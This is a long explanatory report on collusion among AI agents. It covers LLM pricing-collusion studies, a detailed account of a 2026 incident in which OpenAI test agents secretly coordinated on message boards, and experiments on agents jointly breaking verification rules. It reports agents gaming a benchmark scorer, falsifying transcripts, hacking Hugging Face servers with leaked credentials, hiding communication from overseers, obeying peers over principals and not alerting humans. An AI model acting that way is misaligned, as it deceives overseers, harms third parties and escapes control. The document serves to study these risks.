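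The joint refusal and the declared coalition differ only in that the first protects people and the second harms them, so a definition of collusion based on authorisation, secrecy, communication or intention would treat them alike. Some people would still object to the refusal, because the agents could be wrong about the harm and because a group that refuses together is harder to replace than a single agent. If an operator orders an oxygen plant shut down for a necessary repair, agents that refuse because they mistake the order for an attack on the crew could endanger the people they mean to protect.

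The declared coalition falls outside Ren and colleagues' definition because nothing about it is secret. Suppose several fleets announce that they will use all the ice at the lunar south pole to make rocket fuel, and then do so. A settlement that needs the ice for drinking water still loses it, despite the announcement. Openness gives people a chance to object, but it protects them only if they can still stop the plan.

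Secret cooperation can be harmless or even useful. Two agents that find a security flaw in a life-support system might reasonably hide their messages until they repair it, so that attackers cannot exploit it first. Outsiders can also gain from what researchers call collusion. *Manipulating Scrip Systems* (2009) studies networks whose members pay one another for small jobs in a private currency. Members that pool their money need to do less work, which leaves more paid jobs for everyone else. A large group gives many of its jobs to its own members, but outsiders still tend to be better off than if nobody colluded.

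Even authorised cooperation can be collusion, since companies could authorise their agents to fix prices at the customers' expense. The table's answer for the lunar fleet also depends on the plan, since an authorised station could ruin a site that somebody else uses.

### Can sellers collude without messages?

Pricing is a good test of whether collusion needs messages, because sellers can watch one another's prices without communicating directly. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, simulates a market with four sellers, each of which pays 1.00 to supply a unit. If each seller sets its best price given the others' prices, they all charge 1.33 and earn 0.08 each per round. If they priced like a single monopolist, they would charge 2.05 and earn 0.20 each. But a seller that undercut the others at 1.50 would earn 0.34 in that round, while its rivals' profits would fall to 0.08.

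As in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the threat of punishment can make cheating unprofitable. Undercutting the monopoly price earns the cheater an extra 0.14 once, but each later round at the competitive price earns it 0.12 less than the monopoly price would. Two rounds of price war therefore more than cancel the gain, and the threat can work without any communication.

Emilio Calvano and three colleagues showed in 2020 that simple learning programs can come to keep prices high without instructions to do so. They used Q-learning, in which a program estimates the long-run profit from each price it could charge and updates the estimate as results come in. It mostly picks the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another at random. Two of these programs, each learning separately, came to charge more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, the other cut too, and over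 several rounds both raised their prices back to the high level.

Other economists questioned what this proved. According to Lee, two groups of researchers showed that programs can end up with high prices because they stop experimenting too early. Such a program keeps its price high because it has not discovered that undercutting pays, rather than because competitors threaten to retaliate. Critics also doubted that firms would use Q-learning, because training is long and costly and competitors can easily exploit it.

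Language models can arrive at high prices without long training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes an experiment, run 42 times, in which two GPT-4 agents set prices in competition with each other for 300 rounds. The agents could not exchange messages, and their instructions did not mention collusion or that the rival was also a computer. Each agent saw its own results and up to 100 rounds of past prices, and could leave notes for its next round. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level.

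Small changes in the instructions had a large effect. In half of the runs, the prompt repeated the instruction to protect long-run profit, and the agents' total profits came close to a monopolist's. In the other half, the prompt included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more, and the agents charged less, though still more than competitive sellers would. A firm could therefore raise prices by adding an innocent-looking sentence to a prompt.

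Fish and colleagues also examined whether the threat of retaliation kept prices high. On average, an agent responded to a rival's price cut by cutting its own price, and the reaction faded over several rounds. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences from the agents' plans mentioned a price war, but 221 of these leaned towards avoiding one. When the researchers restarted runs from earlier points and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent set substantially higher prices. So concern about price wars can raise prices, though its rarity in the plans suggests that it is only part of the explanation.

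Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the sellers. They used agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and made them patient or short-sighted by changing the period over which the prompt told them to maximise profit:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | About 0% |
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
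| Two, one with less access to market data | 7% |
| Two patient, one a larger model than the other | 21% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

These results fit the theory of punishment fairly well. A future price war does little to deter a short-sighted seller, and a seller that cannot see its rival's past prices cannot reliably detect a cut. If the agents had failed to discover that undercutting pays, the short-sighted pair should have charged high prices too. The high figure for three sellers is harder to explain, since collusion usually becomes more difficult with each additional seller.

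Other language models keep prices high without much threat of punishment. Lee tested the cheapest models from four companies, with step-by-step reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. When all four sellers ran Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. Gemini sellers captured 72% and DeepSeek sellers 24%. GPT sellers captured none because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level and they lost too many customers, which looks more like a mistake than collusion. In mixed markets, once prices had settled, Gemini punished new undercutting only about one time in five.

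Sellers can therefore keep prices high without sending each other messages, at least in simulated markets. Under Rose and colleagues' definition, they have still communicated, because each could see what the others had charged. Under Foxabbott and colleagues' definition, it doesn't matter whether they communicated, since it is enough that the sellers gain and the buyers lose.

Businesses that do not compete can also harm customers together. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso on "vertical tacit collusion", in which an online platform and its sellers each learn to exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping agents. The platform's and sellers' strategies reinforce each other and hurt customers without any explicit agreement.

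### Do the results carry over to real markets?

Keppo and colleagues think collusion among AI sellers is fragile because real firms differ in patience, data and software. In their experiments, a language model paired with a Q-learning program raised prices by only 2% to 8%, and the two did not reach stable collusion within 1,000 rounds. Collusion was most successful with two or three sellers, and real markets may have more.

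Lee's results weaken this argument, at least for differences between AI companies' models. Across 11 combinations of the four models, with 20 runs of 200 rounds each, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive on average than single-model markets, except for the market with one seller of each kind. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than the single-model markets they combined, because Gemini opened at a high price and the others followed. But two GPT sellers were enough to stop any market from settling. The two papers may both be right, because they test different kinds of variety. Sellers that use different vendors' models may still collude, while sellers with different time horizons or unequal data find it harder.

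Neither experiment includes much of what happens in a real market, such as new competitors or managers who overrule the software. The models may also have learned from economics textbooks that price wars are costly, much as critics suspected that models in the naming game were repeating their training data. That explanation is less reassuring here, because a model that sets real prices would have learned from the same textbooks.

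The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from older software, the pricing algorithms that German petrol stations began to adopt widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues report that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competing stations, and by 9% across all markets with competition. Lee adds that margins in the two-station markets rose after both stations adopted the software, but not when only one did. If the algorithms merely predicted demand better, a station should have gained from adopting one alone. This suggests that the programs were reacting to each other, though it does not show whether they did so by punishing price cuts.

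There is no comparable evidence yet for language models. Delta Air Lines has said it uses generative AI to set some domestic fares, but Keppo and colleagues consider such uses too recent to have produced enough public data. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams and co-authors in which firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than other firms. This difference could come from collusion, from each firm independently setting prices better, or from other differences between firms that adopt AI and firms that don't.

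Even clear evidence of high prices might not be enough for a court, because competition law generally requires an agreement. Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department has nevertheless warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." It may also be hard to decide which company to blame. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini led prices upward but earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers, which charged a few cents less and won more customers. A rule that punished only the seller that raised the price first would miss the sellers that profited most.

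## What did OpenAI's agents do when they found one another in 2026?

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages and worked together to cheat on a test. Within three days, some 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators later read the agents' messages and reasoning, and could trace almost hour by hour how this unplanned group formed. The group lasted only days, but it developed a common aim, coordinators, rules and a way to pass on work when a member's time ran out.

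### Who investigated

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, both of which study AI risks. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and worked with about 1,300 transcripts, which they believe cover a little over 90% of the activity on the agents' main message board from 7 to 13 July. Each transcript includes the agent's chain of thought, the text a model produces while it works out what to do next.

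OpenAI set the dates, agreed the questions and could remove anything that was not already public. The investigators say that, apart from cuts they mark in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They could not run the main model themselves, and the agreement did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training.

A more serious weakness is that AI agents did most of the analysis, because many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments. These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They checked samples by hand, but some of the episodes below rest on GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries. The agents under investigation had also falsified entries in at least 7% of the transcripts, though every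 falsification the investigators found was a small test.

OpenAI published its own account on the same day, 26 August, in a technical report and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The two accounts agree on the main events, but OpenAI drew partly on the outside investigation, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### From a request for help to a common aim

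The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving a secret piece of data called a flag, and it may use only the flaw specified in its task. On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents, each on its own isolated virtual computer.

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be attacked through the named flaw. Of the 898 tasks, OpenAI found 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

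The main message board was started by an agent that had concluded, after hours of work, that its task was impossible. It had noticed that other agents were using the same internal service to install software, and that it could leave short texts there for them to find. On the evening of 8 July, it posted a request for ideas. One newcomer to the board wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board." Three hours after the first post, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953.

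Agents had left messages for one another before the main board existed. A smaller board was about five hours old when the main one began, though the main board's founder did not know about it. As early as 12 May, during training, an agent had left a note asking others to upload a missing file, and more agents found such notes the next day. The practice continued until early July, when OpenAI rebuilt the service and erased the messages. About 95% of the agents in the July attack ran on an internal research model that had trained during this period, and OpenAI says training had sometimes reinforced the use of improvised channels. OpenAI had also trained the model to be persistent and to collaborate. The July board therefore shows how quickly agents with this history can form a group, but it is not evidence that other agents would do the same.

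Within an hour of the first message, an agent suggested how to work out the flag for any task without solving it, and another later confirmed that the method worked. OpenAI's version of the test would have accepted these flags, but the agents had read the published description and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the named flaw. The mistake lasted for days, perhaps because an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could not tell the others whether it had passed.

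The mistake also gave the agents a reason to work together. Each had a separate task, but they all expected the same scorer to reject them. If one agent found a general way to deceive it, the rest could copy the method with almost no effort. Wijk and colleagues divide the resulting work into three kinds: substituting easier programs for the ones in the test, altering the record of what the agents had done, and interfering with the scoring itself. This work made up most of the activity on the board from the evening of 9 July until the attack on Hugging Face. By 13 July, the agents had still not found a general way past the scorer.

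### Who gave the orders?

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent introduced itself on the board. It had the same task as the founder but a much larger budget left, and it asked for the founder's notes. The founder reasoned that the new agent could take over the research, and posted a file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent used the file to skip work the founder had already done.

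It then became the group's most important early coordinator. It reasoned that it should delegate instead of doing everything itself, and that too many agents were duplicating one another's work. It sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, which often passed parts of them on to others.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that this coordinator sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% on 9 July and had fallen to about 5% by 11 July. These figures are uncertain because they combine two ways of deciding what counts as an assignment. The investigators also picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator. Because the sample was so small, the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to nearly half.

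Even the leading coordinator gave only about one in ten assignments, and it could not force other agents to obey. In the terms used earlier for dividing work, this was a shared board on which some agents took up coordination. As expected with that arrangement, agents got in one another's way.

### A change of target

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the search for information about the scorer. On 9 July, the founder noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that might contain records of earlier attempts at a similar test, and asked whether anyone had login details. The next morning, another agent found working credentials that their owners had left exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to extract data from one of the company's servers. Another agent repeated the result and shared it.

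A third agent then decided this was more important than its current project and set up a place on the board to organise the work. Hundreds of others joined, and the share of active agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% that day. By the afternoon, about 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned Hugging Face. The agents eventually ran commands on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI.

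The agents' leadership changed when their target did. The early coordinator gave out some assignments for the attack, hoping that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test programs. When agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest. An agent that had made one of the main technical breakthroughs became a leading coordinator instead and assigned others to separate "lanes".

At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including all 11 that the AI analysis had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended their runs, but do not know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Some agents then turned to OpenAI's own systems, and the company began stopping the tests only after an alert on 19 July.

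Many agents recognised that the attack lay outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found one agent that judged the activity malicious and decided to stay out of it. OpenAI quotes two that declined on ethical grounds, and says some agents "walked away" from the group. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none did. Some thought it was not their job or saw no way to do it, and others took their concerns to the board instead.

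### Rules, signatures and lost memories

As the group grew, its members needed to avoid undoing one another's work. They began naming an "owner" for shared files and tools, and posting HOLD to tell others to wait, STOP to tell them to stop, and VETO to block a proposal.

The rules sometimes worked well. In one team, only agent B was allowed to change one shared file. The file disappeared, and B did not reply. Agent D had a spare copy, but it weighed in its reasoning whether breaking the rule would be worse than leaving the file missing. It recalled how another agent had handled an earlier emergency, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. When B returned, it thanked D and accepted the change.

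In another case, an agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, but suspected this might count as manipulating a real person. It asked the team to consent or veto. Another agent vetoed the email, and the first one complied, even though both belonged to a group that was breaking into other people's systems.

Rules did little good when agents followed them only superficially. One agent announced a risky step and said it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it within about 40 seconds. Agents see new messages only when they next check the board, so few could have answered in time. No veto came, and the agent proceeded. In other cases, agents ignored a HOLD. OpenAI quotes a complaint that one agent's programs were blocking a queue and that the agent had ignored requests to pause.

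Agents also accepted permission from one another too easily. One agent stopped because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's system was unauthorised. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation, though the second had no more right to give permission than the first.

Agents could post under one another's names, and on 13 July one admitted doing so by accident. Some agents responded by adding cryptographic signatures to their messages. These are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys for checking their signatures and signed 429 messages. A signature could show that two messages came from the same agent, but not that the agent was honest or had any right to give orders. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

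Other conventions spread by imitation. Late on 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox, a separate place for messages addressed to it, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent came up with the same idea because the main board had become too crowded. Others posted to this mailbox, and agents began to copy the idea. Unlike the letters in the naming game, mailboxes also had a practical advantage.

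The board also served as the group's memory. Occasionally, a technical fault reset an agent's computer to an earlier state and erased the agent's recent memory, but its messages to the others survived. One agent found posts it did not remember writing. Agents started saving copies of their notes on the board, and one set up an automatic log of the resets. Another thought it had spotted a regular pattern in the resets and told a team to prepare for the next wave. The prediction failed, and others quickly corrected it. The belief about the scorer was much harder to correct, because agents could not watch the scoring and report back.

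### Agents that risked their own task

Some questions could be answered only by experiments that might end an agent's run or make it fail its task. The early coordinator appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to volunteer for these experiments. Many of the agents they approached thought they had already lost, because they had seen a flag that the group had worked out using the shortcut and believed the scorer would notice and disqualify them. The agents called this being "poisoned".

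One early volunteer announced that it would try a method and report the result, but its run ended right after the attempt. Within ten minutes, other agents had concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the experiment. Another volunteer got permission to go ahead on the condition that it accept "permadeath". It judged that its own task was probably beyond saving and ran the experiment.

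Volunteers also came under pressure. One had promised to take part but tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it that it was poisoned and had no score to lose, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that it should "please honor commit". In its reasoning, the volunteer weighed its remaining budget against fairness and the value to the group, and decided to go ahead. The investigators could not confirm that it did. An agent that still had a very large budget received a message telling it to sacrifice itself at once, and agreed after reasoning that its own prospects might already be close to zero.

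At least one agent decided not to put the group's needs ahead of its own task. It had been the first to propose a series of such experiments, and several agents had already followed its suggestion. As its own time ran out, it prepared to run one itself, but it called the experiment off minutes before submitting its answer. It had estimated the risk to its own task at perhaps more than 20% and the chance that the experiment would help at under 5%.

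### Self-interest or loyalty?

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. An agent could have several motives:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or infrastructure that the group could share | 66 |
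| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| A way to reset the program in the test | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the collective or returning a favour | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined because they thought it would help with the test, and about a fifth also expressed some concern for others.

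However, the two motives overlap. At least 18 of the 21 agents that wanted to help others must also have wanted information about the scorer, since only three of the 100 did not. That information would have been useful to both an agent and its peers, and sharing it took only a message. An agent that cared only about its own score could therefore have joined the same attack and posted the same discoveries as one that cared about the group.

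Many volunteers had little to lose, so their sacrifices are weaker evidence of loyalty than they seem. As an invented example, suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing, and an experiment would end its run but raise the chances of 700 others by 0.1 percentage points each. The group could expect 0.7 extra passes, so the agent would go ahead even if it valued another agent's pass only 3% as much as its own. If it had a 50% chance of passing, it would have to value another agent's pass about 71% as much. A poisoned agent's sacrifice therefore shows only that it had at least a little concern for the group.

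The clearest signs of loyalty come from agents that helped when they could no longer gain anything. The founder kept passing on its knowledge near the end of its run. Others prepared experiments that would produce results only after the agents had stopped running. One noted in its reasoning that it would never see the evidence, but that providing it would be altruistic. But a model trained to collaborate may continue to do so out of habit, and its stated reasons may not be what caused its behavior. Some agents also seem to have treated requests from their peers as instructions, and one reasoned that it "should obey" the collective.

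Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents free-riding, meaning using the others' work while contributing only to their own tasks. Agents preferred projects that might help them, and a few kept to their own tasks, but most joined whatever work was under way without much thought about who would benefit. The investigators may have missed subtler cases, because none of their 12 systematic searches looked specifically for free-riding.

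Explicit trade was rare too. In one exchange, an agent offered to run a program that might help with another's task if the other did the same in return, and the other agreed. Threats of punishment and enforceable promises, which could keep agents with different aims cooperating, seem to have played little part. The agents already wanted similar things, and most of what they gave one another took almost no effort to provide.

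### The German wiki

Reuters reported another case on 4 September. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the AI researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found that agents had been writing to one another on a little-used German-language wiki for programmers. They counted about 18,000 posts by agents that used more than 3,700 self-chosen names and often identified themselves as OpenAI's. One agent could have used several names, so the number of agents may be different.

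These agents had to look up answers on the web in a series of timed rounds, usually five. They were supposed to be able to read websites but not write to them. Many had the same questions, so an agent that reached a question early could save the others time by posting its answer. They also asked what the next questions would be, because a few minutes' warning helped when a round might last only about a minute.

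According to the software developer Simon Willison's summary of the timeline, agents began posting lists of links on 24 May, and a human moderator removed some of them on 2 June. Activity rose sharply on 16 June, and agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. When they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages, they made backup copies. They stopped on 22 June but returned briefly on 1 and 2 July.

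OpenAI's spokesperson told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face incident and would not have belonged in a report on it. The spokesperson also said that the company had disclosed relevant incidents. OpenAI confirmed the case only after Reuters had reported it (Fortune, 2026). Unnamed employees had told Reuters that executives pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees.

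Volunteers have since looked for similar messages elsewhere. By 10 September, they had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of the finds were small, and nobody had yet linked most of the newly found sites to a company. OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki and promised a framework for disclosing such events within weeks.

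The wiki case shows that the July board was not just a product of one security test, since agents with a different kind of task also found a place to pool their answers. It is weaker evidence about motives, because outsiders can read only the agents' posts, not their reasoning. The evidence also suggests that both groups came from the same company in the same months, in which case the two examples are not fully independent. Wijk and colleagues mention, but do not investigate, reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards, which would be stronger evidence of a general tendency.

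### From a few days to many years

Agents in a long-term project would have to hand work to successors, and the July agents did this without instructions. The founder's notes let a new agent continue its research, and newcomers could learn the group's aim and customs by reading the board. When the leading coordinators stopped on 12 July, much of the activity stopped too, but another agent was coordinating work by the next day. After 13 July, another wave of agents rediscovered the board and adopted its custom of signing messages, so the customs outlasted many of the agents that developed them, though only by days.

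The agents' aim was much easier to share than a plan to settle space. Every agent had a task from the same test, expected the same scorer and stood to benefit within days. None of them had to work towards an outcome that only distant successors would see, or bargain with agents that wanted something else. OpenAI had assigned the tasks, so the agents had not chosen a project of their own, though they pursued their goals by means that many of them knew were forbidden. Of the four origins of a common project, the closest match is expansion as a means of completing tasks that people assigned for other reasons.

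The July agents also depended on OpenAI for everything they ran on, a weakness that a fleet maintaining its own machines in space would not have. An outside process apparently ended hundreds of runs at once, and nothing in the accounts suggests that the agents had prepared for it as a group. Many had volunteered for experiments that might end their runs.

The case gives more reason for concern about goal drift. On 8 July, the agents were trying to solve their assigned tasks. By the next day, many were looking for a general way to cheat, and two days after that, most of those on the board were attacking a company because its files might contain information about a scorer. Each step seemed useful for the one before. Some agents also stopped checking whether their work still served their task and began collecting access and information in case the group could use them. OpenAI quotes one agent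 as writing, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." That agent recognised the change without its principal ordering it to return to the original task, but the group had no rule that would have made it turn back.

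## What do experiments show about cooperation and rule-breaking in AI groups?

AI agents in experiments have broken rules together without being told to, especially when following the rule lost them points. Some agents resisted, and in one test more agents opposed a cheat than used it. Researchers can change one condition in an experiment and keep the rest the same, which lets them separate causes that occurred together in the July attack. But none of the experiments tested an aim that the agents had chosen for themselves, and most lasted hours or less.

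### Told to collude, or merely able to

*Colosseum* ran teams of agents on joint work, such as dividing up software tasks, and measured collusion by regret. It tested 19 models under three conditions. In the first, all agents talked on one public channel. In the second, two agents also had a private channel but no new instructions. In the third, those two had instructions to maximise their own combined score.

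The researchers looked for collusion in actions and words. A pair had an advantage if its members came closer than the other agents to the best score each could have reached. Separately, a language model rated the messages for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Change from the public channel alone | Private channel only | Private channel and told to favour themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose pair gained an advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
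| Models whose rating rose by at least one point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The instruction clearly had an effect, but the evidence for what the researchers call "unprompted collusion" is much weaker. If the private channel made no difference and each model's result were a coin toss, at least 11 of the 19 results would favour the pair about one time in three, and at least 15 would do so only about one time in 100.

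A private channel also gives two agents more room to plan, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate this from the effect of secrecy. In one of their examples without the instruction, an agent privately tells its partner which task it will take and suggests that they avoid duplicating work, as a good teammate would. In the example with the instruction, an agent proposes nudging the others towards the heavy work so that the pair can avoid it.

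Agents that talked about colluding often did not follow through, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". Across the 19 models, the ratings and the advantages were almost unrelated, with correlations of −0.24 without the instruction and −0.14 with it, both small enough to be due to chance. Reading the messages alone would therefore be a poor way to find the pairs that gained.

Colluders also need the power to affect the outcome. In a simulated hospital network, the researchers told some coalitions to damage the overall result even at their own expense. Coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies raised regret to between 0.16 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.04 to 0.09 for teams without such instructions. Coalitions of ordinary departments did less damage, and with one model, Kimi K2, almost none. When colluders claimed authority or traded favours to steer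 the others, their own regret sometimes more than doubled, because they all went for the same attractive task.

In *Voluntary Collusion in Competing LLM Agents with Secret Tools*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) had agents play two games, the river-cleaning game from the section on collusion and a bluffing game. They offered the agents a secret tool for colluding and described it as unfair and harmful to others. The agents could decline the tool, but they used it when it gave them an advantage. They chose to collude without being told to, but they did not have to think of it themselves, and a model might take the presence of a tool as a hint to use it.

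### When following the rule costs points

Agents can also gradually start breaking a rule because obeying it keeps producing bad results. *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of agents worked through ten episodes. In each episode, both agents solved a task, such as testing a piece of Python code, then exchanged messages and voted to accept or reject each other's work. The rule allowed an agent to accept only if it had received its partner's complete log, a record of every step. According to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, the logs averaged 5,289 characters, but an agent could send at most 1,000 per episode. The rule therefore required agents to reject each other's work.

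The points favoured accepting. The pair received 10 points for each vote that matched the truth about the partner's work. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, used the same game with a model that solved about 87% of its tasks. At that rate, the average reward per episode would be:

| Votes | Points for the pair |
|---|---|
| Both reject, as the rule requires | 2.6 |
| One accepts, one rejects | 10 |
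| Both accept | 17.4 |

An agent gains 7.4 points by accepting, whatever its partner does. Each agent therefore has its own reason to break the rule, and the two can end up colluding without an agreement. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, neither has to trust the other or fear betrayal.

Shi and colleagues count an episode as collusive if both agents accept without the log. This happened at least once in 93.6% of sequences across ten models, as Luo and colleagues report. Rzeczpospolita adds that it became the norm in 79% of sequences and occurred in 66% of all episodes. The newspaper describes three paths to it, each with the model that took it most:

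- Open agreement: the agents discussed the problem and agreed that both would accept. Gemini 3.7 Flash did this in 90% of its sequences.
- Following a partner: one agent took the risk and earned the reward, and the other then lowered its standards too. This was the path in 62.5% of GPT-5.6 Luna's sequences.
- Separate decisions: both agents concluded that they could ignore the rule, without discussing it. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 68% of its sequences.

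The agents learned to break the rule from accurate feedback. According to Luo and colleagues, an agent that obeyed the rule received feedback in 87% of episodes that its vote had been wrong. After each episode, the agent wrote a private note that it could read later. By the fourth episode, one agent had written, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and it then accepted. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, 98 of 100 agents using the model Qwen3.6 wrote a note that relaxed the rule before they first broke it. After such a note, an agent that had been rejecting switched to accepting 64% of the time, compared with 11% after other notes. Collusion never appeared in the first episode, so a one-episode test would have missed it.

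But the agents were not motivated only by points. Rzeczpospolita reports that when the researchers rewarded acceptance whether or not the work was correct, Gemini 3.7 Flash's collusion fell from 72% to zero. An agent that cared only about points should have accepted more often, since acceptance now always earned them. According to the newspaper, the model broke the rule only when it could justify doing so as serving the check's purpose, which was to judge the work correctly. The result concerns a single model, which may also have recognised the new reward as a bribe.

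It is debatable whether this was collusion. The agents' votes became more accurate when they broke the rule, and many human inspectors would also stop rejecting good work over a form that nobody could send. But the rule-breaking harms whoever relies on the check, because two agents that always accept will also approve all the faulty work. If each agent is right 87% of the time and their errors are independent, about one episode in four contains at least one faulty piece of work.

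A fine for approving faulty work is a poor remedy because it must grow as the agents improve. Luo and colleagues consider a scheme in which a correct vote earns one point and a wrong one costs one point, plus a fine λ for accepting faulty work. If the partner is right with probability *p*, accepting without evidence still pays more on average than rejecting when

λ < (4*p* − 2) / (1 − *p*)

The fine must exceed about 11 points at 87% accuracy and 196 points at 99%. There seems to be less reason to check a more reliable partner.

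The researchers instead trained a model with a separate score that took away a point for accepting work without the log, even when the work was correct. On ten new task sequences, collusion fell from 65% of episodes to 1%, and the researchers detected no change in how many tasks the agents solved. The trained agents still received feedback that their rejections were wrong. In one case, an agent responded by planning how to obtain the full log instead of relaxing the rule.

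### Stopping collusion once it has started

A group that has formed a habit of breaking a rule may keep it after the original reason has gone. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested this with a shorter version of the same game. He let pairs play until they had colluded twice, saved their memories, and restarted them under different conditions. He tested 15 saved pairs for each of three models: GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted without the log:

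| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the reward continued | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The reward stopped, and the agents knew | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each violation cost 10 points, without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| The reward stopped, and one agent lost its memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |
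| The reward continued, and one agent lost its memory | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| The reward stopped, and both agents lost their memories | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that never received a reward did not collude in any of their ten episodes. So the reward was needed to start the collusion, but usually not to continue it. One Gemini agent recalled that a "pragmatic approach" had worked before and added, "Now, with no rewards, I'm torn," but then accepted.

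The penalty had little effect even though it should have reversed the incentive. If nine out of ten pieces of work are correct, accepting earns 9 points on average but incurs a 10-point penalty, while rejecting earns 1 point. But an agent that sees only a lower total may not work out why it fell. The message that named the violation helped GPT-6-Luna much more than the other two models.

When there was no reward, replacing one member of a pair ended joint collusion because the newcomer followed the rule. The remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73% of its votes with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. When the reward continued, the newcomer learned from the feedback, and the pair often colluded again. GPT-6-Luna pairs colluded within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs when one agent had colluded before, and in 2 of 15 runs when both agents started afresh.

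These results suggest that replacing agents one at a time during a long-term project may not remove a bad habit. Erasing only part of the agents' memory didn't reliably stop collusion either. Cahyono separately removed past messages, private notes and the reasons for earlier votes, and collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and missing record.

Letting the agents send the full log worked best. When Cahyono did this and planted faulty work, the former colluders accepted it in only two of 135 cases. They still cared about errors, but had come to treat a summary as good enough when it was all they could get. The figures may overstate how persistent the habit is, because he used only pairs that had begun to collude within ten episodes. The agents also kept a full transcript of their past, and agents that remember only a summary might behave differently.

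### A cheat and its opponents

*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026) describes a larger test at Google DeepMind that shows how a group can split over cheating. The company's researchers gave 100 Gemini agents 71 mathematical conjectures and told them not to cheat, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The problems ranged from simple exercises to unsolved conjectures, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The agents could post on a bulletin board, send one another direct messages and read a shared library. Every proof that the grading software accepted went into the library.

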